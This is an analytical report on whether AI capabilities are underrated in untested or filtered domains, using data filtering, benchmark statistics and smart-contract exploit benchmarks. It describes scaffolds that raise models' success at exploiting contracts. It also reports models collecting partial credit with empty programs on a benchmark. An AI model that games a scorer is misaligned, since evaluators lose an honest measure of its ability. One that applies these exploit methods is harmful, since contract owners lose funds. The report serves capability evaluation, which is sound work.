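In November 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, a model that generates images from written descriptions. The company had trained it only on images that an automatic filter rated as very unlikely to be pornographic. Users soon complained that it drew people worse than the previous version did.

Stability AI largely agreed. When it released version 2.1 about two weeks later, it explained that the filter had drastically cut the number of people in the training data, which made people harder to generate. The filter was meant to remove nudity, but it also removed many harmless pictures of people. Stability AI loosened the filter and trained the existing model further instead of starting again.

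The filter is the likely cause, but this is not proven. Stability AI knew its data and had little reason to blame its own filter wrongly. But version 2.0 also used a different component to interpret users' descriptions, which could account for some of the complaints. Confirming the cause would require comparing two models that differed only in the filter, and the company did not publish such a comparison.

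The evidence is weaker for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, released in June 2024. Users shared generated pictures of people lying on grass with tangled or missing limbs, and many blamed the removal of nudity from the training data. This is plausible, since artists study nudes to learn anatomy, and Stability AI had filtered out sexual images. The company later admitted that the model had fallen short of its standards. But the model was also fairly small, and nobody outside the company could separate the effect of the filter from the effects of model size or later training.

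### Where Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from

Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, is the most striking testimony for transfer. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that the company's previous model, Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In tests on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets, and Opus 4.6 took full control of none. The British AI Security Institute ran its own tests and found that Mythos Preview outperformed earlier models, which had already been improving fast.

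Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the capabilities to "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", which they say help the model both repair flaws and exploit them.

Carlini and colleagues do not claim that Anthropic left computer security out of the training data. Public code and discussions of it contain many security flaws, and a model that practises programming will also practise fixing bugs. A month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Mythos Preview may have needed to add only the ability to exploit flaws to skills that earlier models already had.

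The explanation is also hard to check. Anthropic published no matched model that lacked the coding practice or the security material, and outsiders cannot build one. A company also has reason to prefer this explanation, since it might like to be known for a model that became excellent at hacking without being trained for it, and would certainly not want to be known for training one to hack deliberately. Still, only Anthropic knows what it trained the model to do, and its account fits what is known about transfer.

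It is also compatible with the filtering experiments. A model trained without cybersecurity papers will be worse at predicting those papers, as Roland and colleagues found, because it lacks their facts and terms. Attacking a program depends more on reading code and on forming and testing guesses. Each test shows whether a guess was right, so a model that keeps trying can make up for some of the knowledge it lacks. The progress in Solidity that surprised Yukseloglu may have a similar explanation.

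### When leaving a domain out keeps ability low

Leaving a domain out of the training data works best when the domain depends on specific facts that only a few documents contain. The developer has to remove nearly all of those documents, along with stray passages elsewhere, and users must be unable to restore the material through search, pasted documents or further training. Weapons-related biology in a text model comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, as long as the model can't look things up.

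Leaving a domain out of training weakens a model's performance there much less when the tasks mainly require coding, planning or careful reading, when the model can test its own answers, or when the missing material is easy to find. Smart-contract security and the mathematics of gambling fit this description well. Synthetic chemistry fits only partly, because a model can carry over its skill at reading papers and planning but still lacks the rare facts and the feel for laboratory work.

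The researchers in these experiments worked hard to delete a subject. None of them tested the milder form of avoidance that Yukseloglu described, a shortage of practice tasks. That form should leave a smaller deficit, since the model still reads about the subject. The second premise is therefore more plausible for domains that developers neglected than for domains they deliberately filtered out.

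Model size is the largest remaining uncertainty. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models kept widening up to 5 billion parameters, the largest size in these comparisons. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a missing skill from the few examples that get past a filter or from a few more that a search tool finds.

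## What an untested domain does to the estimate

The third premise is that people underrate a model in a domain where nobody has tested it. Whether this is true depends on what they use in place of the missing result. They might use the last measured score or a prediction from tests in other domains. Both can mislead, and not always in the same direction.

### Scores that are missing for a reason

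Suppose a school tests its pupils in eight of their ten subjects. If it chose the eight at random, the pupils' average would be a fair guess for the other two. That guess would be too high if the school skipped the two subjects because it had no teachers for them, and too low if it skipped them because every pupil had got full marks the year before.

Statisticians call data "missing completely at random" when the gaps have nothing to do with the scores, as when lots decide which scores are missing. The confusingly named "missing at random" covers gaps that depend only on things the analyst can see and allow for. For example, an old model may lack a score on a new benchmark because of its release date, which is public. Data are "missing not at random" when the gaps still depend on the unseen scores after the analyst has allowed for everything visible.

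Scores from a stigmatized domain are probably "missing not at random", meaning that whether a score is missing is related to what it would have been. A developer that skips gambling tests to protect its reputation doesn't know the score, but the same concern may have kept gambling practice out of the training, which would lower the score. The tested domains would then be the ones the model had practised, and their average would overstate its ability in the untested ones. Outsiders can't correct for this because they can't see the training data. If a developer instead tests a domain and withholds the result because it is alarming, the average of the published scores would understate the model's ability in that domain.

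Refusals also leave gaps in the data. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) simulates all three patterns of missing data and groups safety refusals with slow connections and usage limits, as gaps that arise completely at random. This assumption is convenient for most benchmarks but poor for dangerous subjects, where a model refuses because of what the question is about.

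The public record has many gaps even for respectable subjects. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) compiled a table of published scores for 84 leading models on 133 benchmarks, and only 23.3% of its cells could be filled. Popular models on popular benchmarks were over-represented. These gaps don't include domains for which nobody has written a benchmark, since those domains have no column in the table.

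### A model of the guess

The following equation gives the chance that a model succeeds at a task:

P(success) = σ(θ + δ − b)

Here θ is the model's general ability, b is the difficulty of the task, and δ is how much better or worse the model is in this domain than its general ability predicts. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability. A sum of 0 gives a 50% chance of success, and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

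Analysts estimate θ from the domains they have tested, so δ averages roughly zero across those domains but may not across untested ones.

On tasks of difficulty b = 2 in a domain where δ = 0, a model with θ = 0 succeeds 12% of the time. Its successor, with θ = 2, succeeds 50% of the time, but nobody tests it in this domain. Someone who carries the old figure forward will be 38 points too low, while someone who predicts from the successor's progress elsewhere will be exactly right, but only because δ is zero. The table covers other values of the successor's δ.

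| Successor's δ | True success rate | Old figure of 12% | Prediction of 50% from other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 73% | 61 points too low | 23 points too low |
| 0 | 50% | 38 points too low | correct |
| −1 | 27% | 15 points too low | 23 points too high |
| −2 | 12% | correct | 38 points too high |

If δ varies across domains with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the successor's true success rate will lie between about 12% and 88% in 95% of cases. The old figure will be too low about 98% of the time, while the prediction from other domains will be too high as often as too low. On average, the old figure will be wrong by 38 points and the prediction by about 17.

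Now suppose the developer also left the domain out of training, and this lowers the average δ to −1. The old figure is still too low in 84% of cases, but the prediction from other domains is now too high in 84% of cases. So the third premise holds for people who rely on old scores, but not for people who assume the model has improved as much in this domain as in the others.

An old score is still useful if forecasters adjust it, because it reflects both the difficulty of the tasks and the model's strength or weakness in the domain, which tests in other domains don't measure. They can convert the score to log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), add the growth in general ability and convert the result back to a percentage. In the example, 12% is −2 on the log-odds scale, and adding 2 gives 0, which is 50%. If the old model had scored 27%, the same method would give 73%. The method assumes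 that δ hasn't changed between models, so it fails if the developer has begun or stopped training in the domain.

In a domain nobody has tested, the forecaster doesn't know the difficulty either. Tasks that look like b = 2 might be b = 1 or b = 3, which would change the successor's success rate to 73% or 27%. That error is as large as the one from a δ of 1 in either direction.

### How well one number predicts the rest

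The effect of leaving a domain untested depends on the spread of δ. If models' abilities rose and fell together across all subjects, δ would stay close to zero and a missing test would do little harm, but if their abilities were unrelated, tests in other subjects would not help estimate ability in the untested one.

The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely used index of general ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) explains the method behind it. The method gives each model a single ability and each benchmark a difficulty, as in the equation, but it has no δ and adds a slope for how sharply scores on each benchmark rise with ability. The paper fits it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the single ability number explained an average of 81% of the variation between models.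 With a looser cut-off of 25 scores, it explained 71%.

Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the two companies optimize for different things. In the equation, Claude would have a positive δ for programming. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may get a low index value even if it is very capable in its own domain.

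Other researchers have measured how much of the variation in scores lies along one dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts it at 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) at almost 70%. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives only about half. The percentages aren't strictly comparable because the models, benchmarks and statistical methods differ, but all three are low enough that δ could be substantial.

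Hiding a known score and trying to predict it imitates an untested domain more closely. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, did this for four benchmarks meant to resemble paid professional work, using 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study. A plain average of a model's other scores explained 77% of the variation in the hidden ones, and a three-factor summary explained 81%. The release date and other basic facts about the model explained 46% without any other scores, so even a forecaster with no test results has some reason to raise an old estimate for a newer model.

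Zhu's result gives a rough check on the spread of δ in the worked example. Explaining 77% of the variation in scores leaves errors with a standard deviation about 0.48 times that of the scores, because √(1 − 0.77) ≈ 0.48. If models' log-odds on a benchmark are centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2, about two-thirds of the models score between 12% and 88%, and the errors have a standard deviation of about 1.

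Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest of their table, using two underlying numbers per model. Half of their predictions were within 4.6 points of the true score, compared with 16 points in the worked example. A standard deviation of 1 may therefore be too pessimistic for ordinary benchmarks.

Other models already had scores on the hidden benchmarks, which showed how hard those benchmarks were. An avoided domain would lack such scores. Zhu hid one professional benchmark at a time and left the other three visible, and says that hiding all four would have been a sharper test. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed most of the other models' scores on a benchmark, or removed the benchmarks that tracked it most closely, their predictions got worse. Removing the other benchmarks on the same subject made no detectable difference. A test of programming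 or mathematics might therefore predict a gambling score as well as other gambling tests would, but only if it tracks gambling ability closely, and finding such a test requires some gambling scores.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) also directly supports including δ in the equation. It compared six possible structures using answers from more than 4,000 openly available models. A structure with one general ability and a separate factor for each benchmark, which is close to θ + δ, ranked correct answers above wrong ones 95% of the time on held-out data. The figure for general ability alone was 90%. Six unrelated factors with no general ability also reached 95%, but they fitted the overall pattern of correlations less well. The separate factors are estimated from answers to the benchmarks in question, so they confirm that δ exists but don't give its value in an untested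 domain.

### One ability, or many that grow together

Benchmarks may agree partly because models improve over time, rather than because the benchmarks measure a shared skill. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so almost any two benchmarks will rank them in a similar order. In Epoch AI's data, the median rank correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 across categories. Epoch AI cautions that correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks whose results span many years. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor.

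Model size has a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Zhu, Kearns, 2026) adjusted scores for model size, and the average correlation between test items fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked at four benchmarks in successive periods. The leading factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% among those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. If this is a real trend, general ability is becoming a worse guide to ability in any particular domain. But the last period contains only four models, as Krakauer acknowledges, which is far too few to establish a trend.

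Epoch AI describes two explanations for the high correlations. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve all of them at once because customers want them all. The two worlds produce nearly the same benchmark scores. Claude models are strong at programming but less exceptional at advanced mathematics, which Epoch AI sees as slight evidence for the contingent world.

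The two explanations imply different results for an avoided domain. In a deep world, the successor in the example improves from 12% to 50% whether or not anyone trains it in the domain. In a fully contingent world, models don't improve in a domain that gets no investment. The successor's general ability rises by 2, but its δ falls by 2, so it still succeeds 12% of the time. The old figure is then still correct, and an estimate extrapolated from progress in other domains is 38 points too high. The filtering experiments suggest that the truth is in between, since the protein models trained without viral proteins improved about a third as much on viruses as the unfiltered ones did.

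Epoch AI suggests distinguishing between the two possibilities by finding an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether scores on it track general ability. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't tell what is unusual for it. A stigmatized domain would be an excellent candidate if the developer confirmed that it had given the model no practice tasks in that domain.

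Such a test could use the method behind Epoch AI's index. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) applies a version of it to a single field, computer science research and development, and places AI agents and tasks on one scale. Researchers could build a similar scale for casino mathematics and measure δ as the difference between each model's position on it and the position its general ability would predict.

### Old scores in circulation

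The best evidence on whether people rely on outdated figures concerns academic papers. For *Frontier Lag*, first released in May 2026, Gringras and Salahshoor searched a large index of research for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that tested named language models on practical tasks. A language model screened 112,303 candidates and extracted details from the 18,574 that qualified, and the researchers checked some of its judgments against human coding. They then used Epoch AI's index to compare the best model tested in each paper with the best model publicly available at the time of the test.

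The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind, about half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which Epoch AI set at 130 and 150 on its scale. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year. In 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, the best model tested was GPT-3.5 or older, including papers that mentioned only "ChatGPT" without a version. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested, and that share was rising.

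The direction of the gap is much more certain than its size. Most papers omit the test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed it was 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a full year lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers with a stated test date and a tested model on the index, the median gap was 3.52. Researchers who stated a date may also have been more careful than most in other ways, so the gap in their papers may not be typical.

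A paper can test a model that lags behind the best one and still reach the right conclusion. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests with newer models, and some of the reported failures might well have persisted. They had also expected papers with negative conclusions to lag further behind than papers with positive ones, but they did not find this. The academic literature seems to be out of date in general.

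This is fairly good support for the third premise as a claim about the public. Readers who learn about "AI" from these papers are learning about models that others have since overtaken, and will tend to underrate the current ones wherever progress has continued. It is much weaker support for a claim about developers, who have access to their newest models and don't need to wait for a journal. The study also provides no evidence about stigma, because the fields it covers (medicine, law, programming, education and scientific reasoning) are all respectable. The problem could be worse in an avoided domain, because fewer people would produce new figures to replace the old ones, but nobody has measured this.

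### Taking a jump apart

The fourth premise is that late tests reveal ability people had missed. A late test often gives a much higher score than the previous one, but scores can rise for several reasons other than an improvement in the model.

Suppose someone finally tests the successor in the example with a better scaffold than the first tester used. The better scaffold adds one point of log-odds, which raises the success rate from 50% to 73%. The last published figure was 12%, so the reported jump is 61 points. The scaffold accounts for 23 of those points. The rest come from the model's general ability, which grew as much as it had on every other test and did not change suddenly.

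To find out how much each contributed, a tester would need four results.

| | First scaffold | Better scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 12% | 27% |
| Successor | 50% | 73% |

Even these don't give a unique answer in percentage points. If the model changes first, growth adds 38 points and the scaffold adds 23. If the scaffold changes first, it adds 15 points and growth adds 46. Each change adds more points when it comes second in this example because the curve is steepest in the middle. On the log-odds scale, growth adds 2 and the scaffold adds 1 in either order.

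The 27% matters most for the fourth premise. With a competent effort, the old model could have succeeded 27% of the time, so the first test missed 15 points of existing ability. The remaining 46 points are new ability in the successor. People who still applied the 12% to the successor underrated it by the full 61 points, but because they hadn't updated their estimate for the new model, not because the old model already had that much ability. Headlines about a late test rarely distinguish between the two mistakes. The rise in smart-contract scores while Paradigm and OpenAI were building their test is ambiguous in the same way. Resolving the ambiguity requires running the old model again, which may be impossible if its developer has withdrawn it.

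Refusals, contamination and scoring rules can widen the gap further. If the old model had refused a third of the tasks at random, its published score would have been 8% instead of 12%. If a tenth of the tasks had leaked into the successor's training data and it recalled those answers, its score would rise from 73% to 76%. If the new tester also counted a task as solved when either of two independent attempts succeeded, the score would rise to 93%. Published scores would then have risen from 8% to 93%, while the capability had risen from 27% to 73%.

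The scoring rule can also make steady progress look abrupt. Suppose a model's success rate on each step of a ten-step task rises from 80% to 95%. A tester who gives credit for each step sees a gain of 15 points, while one who requires all ten steps to be right sees the score rise from 11% to 60%.

Each part has its own check.

| Part of the jump | How to check for it |
|---|---|
| Growth since the last test | Run both models in the same set-up |
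| Better elicitation | Run the old model with the new scaffold |
| Fewer refusals | Count refusals separately, or use helpful-only versions |
| Contamination | Compare scores on the old tasks and on newly written ones |
| Change of metric | Rescore the old transcripts by the new rule |

### How much elicitation has added

Two cases from 2024 show that a scaffold as good as the one in the example is realistic. In April, Meta released a set of security tests for language models, described in *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024). Some of the tests required models to find and exploit memory errors in short programs. No model came close to passing these, as SC Magazine reported in *Google framework helps LLMs perform basic vulnerability research*.

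Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, described Project Naptime, a scaffold designed to let a model work more like a human security researcher. The model could browse the code, run programs and use a debugger, and the software automatically checked whether an answer worked. The top score, out of 1, rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on one group of tasks and from 0.24 to 0.76 on another. If the scores are treated as success rates, the second gain is about 2.3 in log-odds, more than twice the gain from the scaffold in the example. Part of the gain came from more generous scoring, because Naptime also gave the models repeated attempts.

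In December 2024 the non-profit Palisade Research reported a similar result on InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking problems at about the level of a high-school contest. Its agents solved 95% of them, compared with 29% reported by Google DeepMind researchers earlier that year and 72% by another team. Palisade used simple methods: better prompts, ordinary software tools and several attempts at each problem. But the teams used different models, so the 66-point gap between Palisade's result and DeepMind's reflects both more capable models and better elicitation.

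Both cases involve hacking, which the leading developers were already testing in 2024. Good testers in a well-studied domain still missed most of what the models could do. This makes low first scores in neglected domains less trustworthy, but it also weakens the argument that neglect is the main problem.

Gringras and Salahshoor tried to break down a single benchmark result in more detail, and their attempt shows how hard this is with public data. They started from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on a well-known set of programming tasks and estimated the effect of nine successive downgrades, such as weaker reasoning, a worse scaffold and no tools, which together lowered the score to 9.9%. Only three of the nine steps rest on direct comparisons on that benchmark, and each of those also involves a change of model. For instance, the step labelled as a loss of reasoning also replaces Opus 4.6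 with the older Opus 4. They interpolated the other six steps from the closest comparisons they could find. They offer the whole breakdown as an illustration, and it is not a measurement of how much elicitation matters.

### Telling refusal from inability

Refusals should be counted separately from failures because they can account for most of a low score in dangerous domains. In the casino example, the public model solved 15 of 100 tasks and refused 40, so it could have been able to solve anywhere from 15 tasks, if it could do none of those it refused, to 55, if it could do them all. Only the result from the helpful-only version showed where in that range the model's ability fell.

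*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting these things separately, in a three-part profile. The first part is knowledge, estimated from multiple-choice questions with a statistical model that accounts for each question's difficulty. The second is defence, tested by an automated attacker that tries over several turns to get the model to cooperate. The third is harm, meaning how usable the model's answers would be to someone with bad intentions. Harm is scored only when the model answers, and the profile also reports how often the model does not answer.

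They also distinguish between two kinds of non-answer. Either the model writes that it won't help, or the company's service blocks the exchange and returns nothing, in which case the tester learns little about the model itself. For one of the twelve commercial models they tested on chemical and biological questions, the rate of these silent blocks reached 78.6%. A tester who counted every empty reply as a failure would have badly misjudged what that model knew, while one who counted them as refusals would have attributed a separate filter's blocks to the model.

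The profile's measures of knowledge, defence and harm were only loosely related across the twelve models, with correlations from about 0.33 to 0.56. Models with similar knowledge differed widely in how well they resisted the attacker, and the most resistant models gave answers that were no less usable when an attack succeeded. A high refusal rate is therefore a poor reason to believe that a model lacks dangerous ability. With only twelve models, though, the exact correlations could easily change if another dozen were tested.

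The harm scores also need some caution. Jin and colleagues used a language model as the judge and compared its marks with those of three human experts. The judge ranked the models in a broadly similar order, but on a 100-point scale its marks were 23.8 points higher for defence and 18.4 points higher for harm. Jin and colleagues therefore use its scores to rank models, not to measure how dangerous each one is.

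The separation is also limited because the harm score covers only the questions a model answered. The score will be too low if the model mostly refuses the questions it could answer most dangerously, and too high if it mostly refuses questions it would have answered poorly. Running the same questions on a helpful-only version of the model would show which is true, but developers seldom give outside testers access to one.

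## Smart contracts: a domain measured late

Smart-contract security is the most direct check of these premises, because researchers built several tests of it within about a year. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, that pays out money according to its code without a person approving each payment. The code and the balance are usually public, so a stranger who finds a flaw may be able to take the money directly, and normally nobody can reverse the theft. In November 2025, an attacker took more than $120 million from the trading application Balancer by exploiting the direction in which it rounded numbers.

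The same properties make theft easy to score. A blockchain processes one transaction at a time, and the same transactions from the same starting point always give the same result. A tester can therefore copy the chain as it stood just before a real theft, run the copy on an isolated computer and let a model attack it. If the model ends up with more money than it started with, the attack worked. No real money moves, and no human has to judge the answer. The scoring rule still needs care. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an early version of its test gave partial credit to any attack program that compiled, and that models collected this credit by submitting empty programs.

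### What Yukseloglu expected

Yukseloglu, who had expected to supply the AI companies with crypto data, said in the Bankless interview that models became good at Solidity much faster, and with much less input, than his team expected. He attributed this partly to transfer, saying that a model that learns poetry in English and biology in Spanish can write a poem in Spanish without anyone teaching it to. His other explanation was that a computer can check whether an attack on a contract worked, which gives the model a clear signal to learn from.

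The second explanation could mean two things. A clear signal makes training more effective only if a developer trains the model on contracts, and Yukseloglu said the AI companies had few crypto training environments. The signal could also help a model correct its mistakes during a task, which requires no crypto training.

Yukseloglu recalled his expectations after the scores had risen, and he had not published a forecast. His mistake also differed from the one in the third premise. He thought the existing models were weak at Solidity, and the early scores suggest he was right, but he misjudged how much help the next models would need.

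### The first outside tests

*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) tested models on real thefts before either of the best-known benchmarks appeared. Its scaffold, A1, let a model read a contract's code and current state, write an attack and run it on a copy of the blockchain. If the attack failed, A1 returned the error and the model tried again, for up to five turns. Gervais and Zhou ran six models twice each on 36 thefts from 2021 to 2025, and at least one model succeeded on 26 of them. The attacks took $9.33 million in simulation, although one theft accounted for $8.59 million of that.

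Feedback greatly improved the models' success rates. OpenAI's o3-pro succeeded on its first turn in 13.9% of runs and within five turns in 54.2%. The cheaper o3 rose from 12.5% to 43.1%. *Prompt to Pwn* (2025), another early test, found a similar effect, with success rising from 27% in one turn to 58% in up to four. The models it tested mostly managed attacks on a single contract, whereas human experts can combine flaws in several.

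Most of the thefts in the A1 experiment happened before o3-pro's training data ended in June 2024, so that data may have included accounts of them. The model exploited four of the five later cases in at least one of its two runs. But those five were among nine cases that Gervais and Zhou added to 27 from an existing benchmark. Together, the models solved all nine added cases and 17 of the other 27. The added cases were probably easier, so the four successes out of five are encouraging but not typical.

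Even 17 of 27 was a respectable result, since ItyFuzz, a conventional tool that attacks contracts with many automatically generated inputs, succeeded on ten. So by July 2025, readers of the security literature could have known that general-purpose models were good at stealing from contracts.

### SCONE-bench and the rise from 2%

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues released SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 smart contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. They built it in a project run by Anthropic and the research-training programme MATS. The model receives a contract's source code and information such as its balances, and has an hour to write an attack that gains at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's native currency. Ten models each had up to eight attempts per contract. In simulation, the models together exploited 207 contracts and took $550.1 million.

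To limit contamination, Xiao and colleagues looked separately at 34 contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training cutoffs. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of them, for a maximum of $4.6 million.

Two contracts accounted for 92% of that money, so the other 17 were worth about $370,000 in total. On one of the two, Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million and GPT-5 took $1.12 million. Opus 4.5 took more because it also drained other pools of money with the same flaw. That contract supplied about 95% of what Opus 4.5 took from the recent cases. Xiao and colleagues report that the amount the best models took doubled roughly every 1.3 months. They prefer to count dollars because attackers care about money. That is reasonable, but with so few valuable contracts, the trend depends heavily on how well each model did on one or two of them.

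They also write that in one year, AI agents went from exploiting 2% of the recent flaws to 55.88%. The two figures aren't directly comparable. The later one is 19 out of 34 and combines the successes of three models. The earlier one can't be a share of the same 34 contracts, because 2% of 34 is less than one contract. Xiao and colleagues don't explain how they calculated it. It might be an average over many attempts, or one success among the 48 contracts in their data that attackers exploited from January 2025 onwards.

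The cutoff dates changed too. OODA Loop's *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* quotes an early version of the announcement that used March 2025 for every model. The current version counts only thefts after 1 June for Opus 4.5. Under the later cutoff, Opus 4.5 alone exploited 13 of 20 contracts (65%), so the high final score did not come from combining three models. The rise was probably large, but its exact size is unknown.

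Xiao and colleagues also conclude that AI agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025. This goes beyond their data, because they excluded thefts that relied on stolen keys or on deceiving people, and they pointed the models at contracts already known to be flawed.

A second experiment avoided that advantage. From 9.4 million recently created contracts, Xiao and colleagues selected the 2,849 that had public code, recent trading and at least $1,000 available to trade. None had a known flaw. With one attempt per contract, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, which leaves a profit of $218.

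The sums are tiny, but this is the clearest evidence in the study that the models could do more than recall old attacks. Four days after the models found one of the flaws, a thief used it to steal about $1,000. But the experiment can't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many other flaws the 2,849 contracts contained.

### EVMbench and its changing figures

EVMbench, which OpenAI and Paradigm released in February 2026, tests models on 117 serious flaws from 40 audits. Human auditors found these flaws, many of them in public competitions. The benchmark has three modes. In the detection mode, a model reads the code and reports flaws, and its score is the share of the auditors' findings that it also reports. In the patching mode, it has to repair the code without breaking anything else. In the exploit mode, it has to drain money from contracts on an isolated blockchain. GPT-5 scored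 33.3% in the exploit mode, and GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released about six months later, scored 71.0%.

Reports from the launch give slightly different numbers. The Paypers' *OpenAI and Paradigm launch EVMbench smart contract benchmark* has 31.9% for GPT-5 and 72.2% for GPT-5.3-Codex. The launch version contained 120 flaws, of which 24 were in the exploit mode. Removing one of the 24 would account for both changes:

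| Model | Launch version | After removing one flaw |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.67 of 24 = 31.9% | 7.67 of 23 = 33.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 17.33 of 24 = 72.2% | 16.33 of 23 = 71.0% |

On this reading, the newer model got full marks for the missing flaw and GPT-5 got none. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since OpenAI gave no reason for the change in its announcement. A review by the security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) may have prompted it. The review covered part of EVMbench and found at least four flaws labelled high-severity that an attacker could not exploit.

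Yukseloglu gave a lower starting point for the rise, telling Bankless that models found about 12 to 13% of the flaws when work on EVMbench began, around six months before the interview. GPT-5 was already available by then, and it scores 33.3% on the finished test. He may have been thinking of an older model, or the unfinished test may have had a weaker scaffold. If the scaffold was weaker, part of his rise "from under 20% to over 70%" came from better testing. The published scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex are a safer measure of growth.

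Yukseloglu said his team used flaws from after the models' training cutoffs, but *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) found that about 36 of the 40 audits came from contests that ended before August 2025. Newer models could have been trained on many of the published findings. If GPT-5.3-Codex was trained on more of them than GPT-5, some of its improvement would be due to contamination.

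Peng and colleagues also reran the exploit mode. GPT-5.3-Codex scored between 41.4% and 49.7%, depending on how much reasoning they asked for, compared with 72.2% in the original study. The best model in their run was Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 61.1%. Their scores could be too low, because they ran most configurations only once, reached the models through an outside service, and some tasks timed out. Whatever the cause, two teams testing the same model on the same tasks got results more than 20 points apart, a gap over half as large as the reported improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.3-Codex.

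### No successes in 110 attempts

A different part of Peng and colleagues' study poses the main challenge to the high scores. They collected 22 real thefts from after mid-February 2026, so that no model could have read about them in training. Claude Opus 4.6 detected the flaw in 13 (65%) of the 20 cases they managed to grade for it. They then gave five agents, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, one attempt each of up to six hours to exploit the flaw in each of the 22 cases. None of the 110 attempts made a profit.

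EVMbench had concluded that the main obstacle is finding a flaw, and that exploiting it is comparatively easy. In that study, GPT-5.2's exploit score rose from 62.5% to 95.8% when it was given detailed hints. Peng and colleagues' agents found many of the flaws but could exploit none of them. According to Peng and colleagues, the agents spent most of their time reading code without settling on a plan, gave up after repeated failures or couldn't put the necessary steps in order.

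Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If the attempts are independent, 22 failures in a row reject a success rate of 13% or more for any one agent at the usual 5% significance level. The result shows that these agents, set up in this way, were poor at exploiting recent flaws.

Two months later, Anthropic published results that seem to show the opposite. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports SCONE-bench results on 12 thefts reported after 1 January 2026, again later than the models' training data. Claude Mythos Preview exploited the contracts in all 12 cases, taking $35 million in simulation, $15 million more than the next-best model.

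A stronger model explains only part of the contrast, since the runner-up still took about $20 million. The two set-ups also differed a great deal, and Huang and colleagues used a third one.

| | Peng and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thefts | 22, after mid-February 2026 | 12, reported after 1 January 2026 | 200, drawn from 2020–2026 |
| Attempts | One, up to six hours | Best of eight | Repeated tries within 30 minutes |
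| Information about the flaw | None | None | Its type and the function that contains it |
| Measure | Whether the attack made a net profit | Dollars taken | Share of the real thief's profit |
| Top exploit result | 0 of 22 for every agent | 12 of 12 (Mythos Preview) | 43.7% (GPT-5.5) |

Mythos Preview's perfect score doesn't mean that it succeeds on every attempt, because it had eight tries at each contract. A model with an independent 30% chance of success per attempt would exploit a given contract at least once in eight tries about 94% of the time, and would have a roughly even chance of exploiting all 12. Failed attempts matter little to a thief, because on a private copy of the blockchain they use only computing time.

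Starting money may also matter. In the original SCONE-bench, the agent starts with a million units of the blockchain's currency. Real thieves often borrow what they need through a flash loan, which they take out and repay within a single transaction. Peng and colleagues' agents had to prepare the funds for their attacks and often failed to combine loans with the other steps. If the May update kept the original rules, its agents could skip this work.

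The most informative comparison is between two tests of the same model. Opus 4.6, running in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, failed at all 22 thefts in Peng and colleagues' test. In the same scaffold, it scored 37.4% on Huang and colleagues' test, which also uses copies of real blockchains. Huang and colleagues told the model where the flaw was, gave it a tool that calculated the profit from each attempted attack, and switched off safety filters where developers allowed it.

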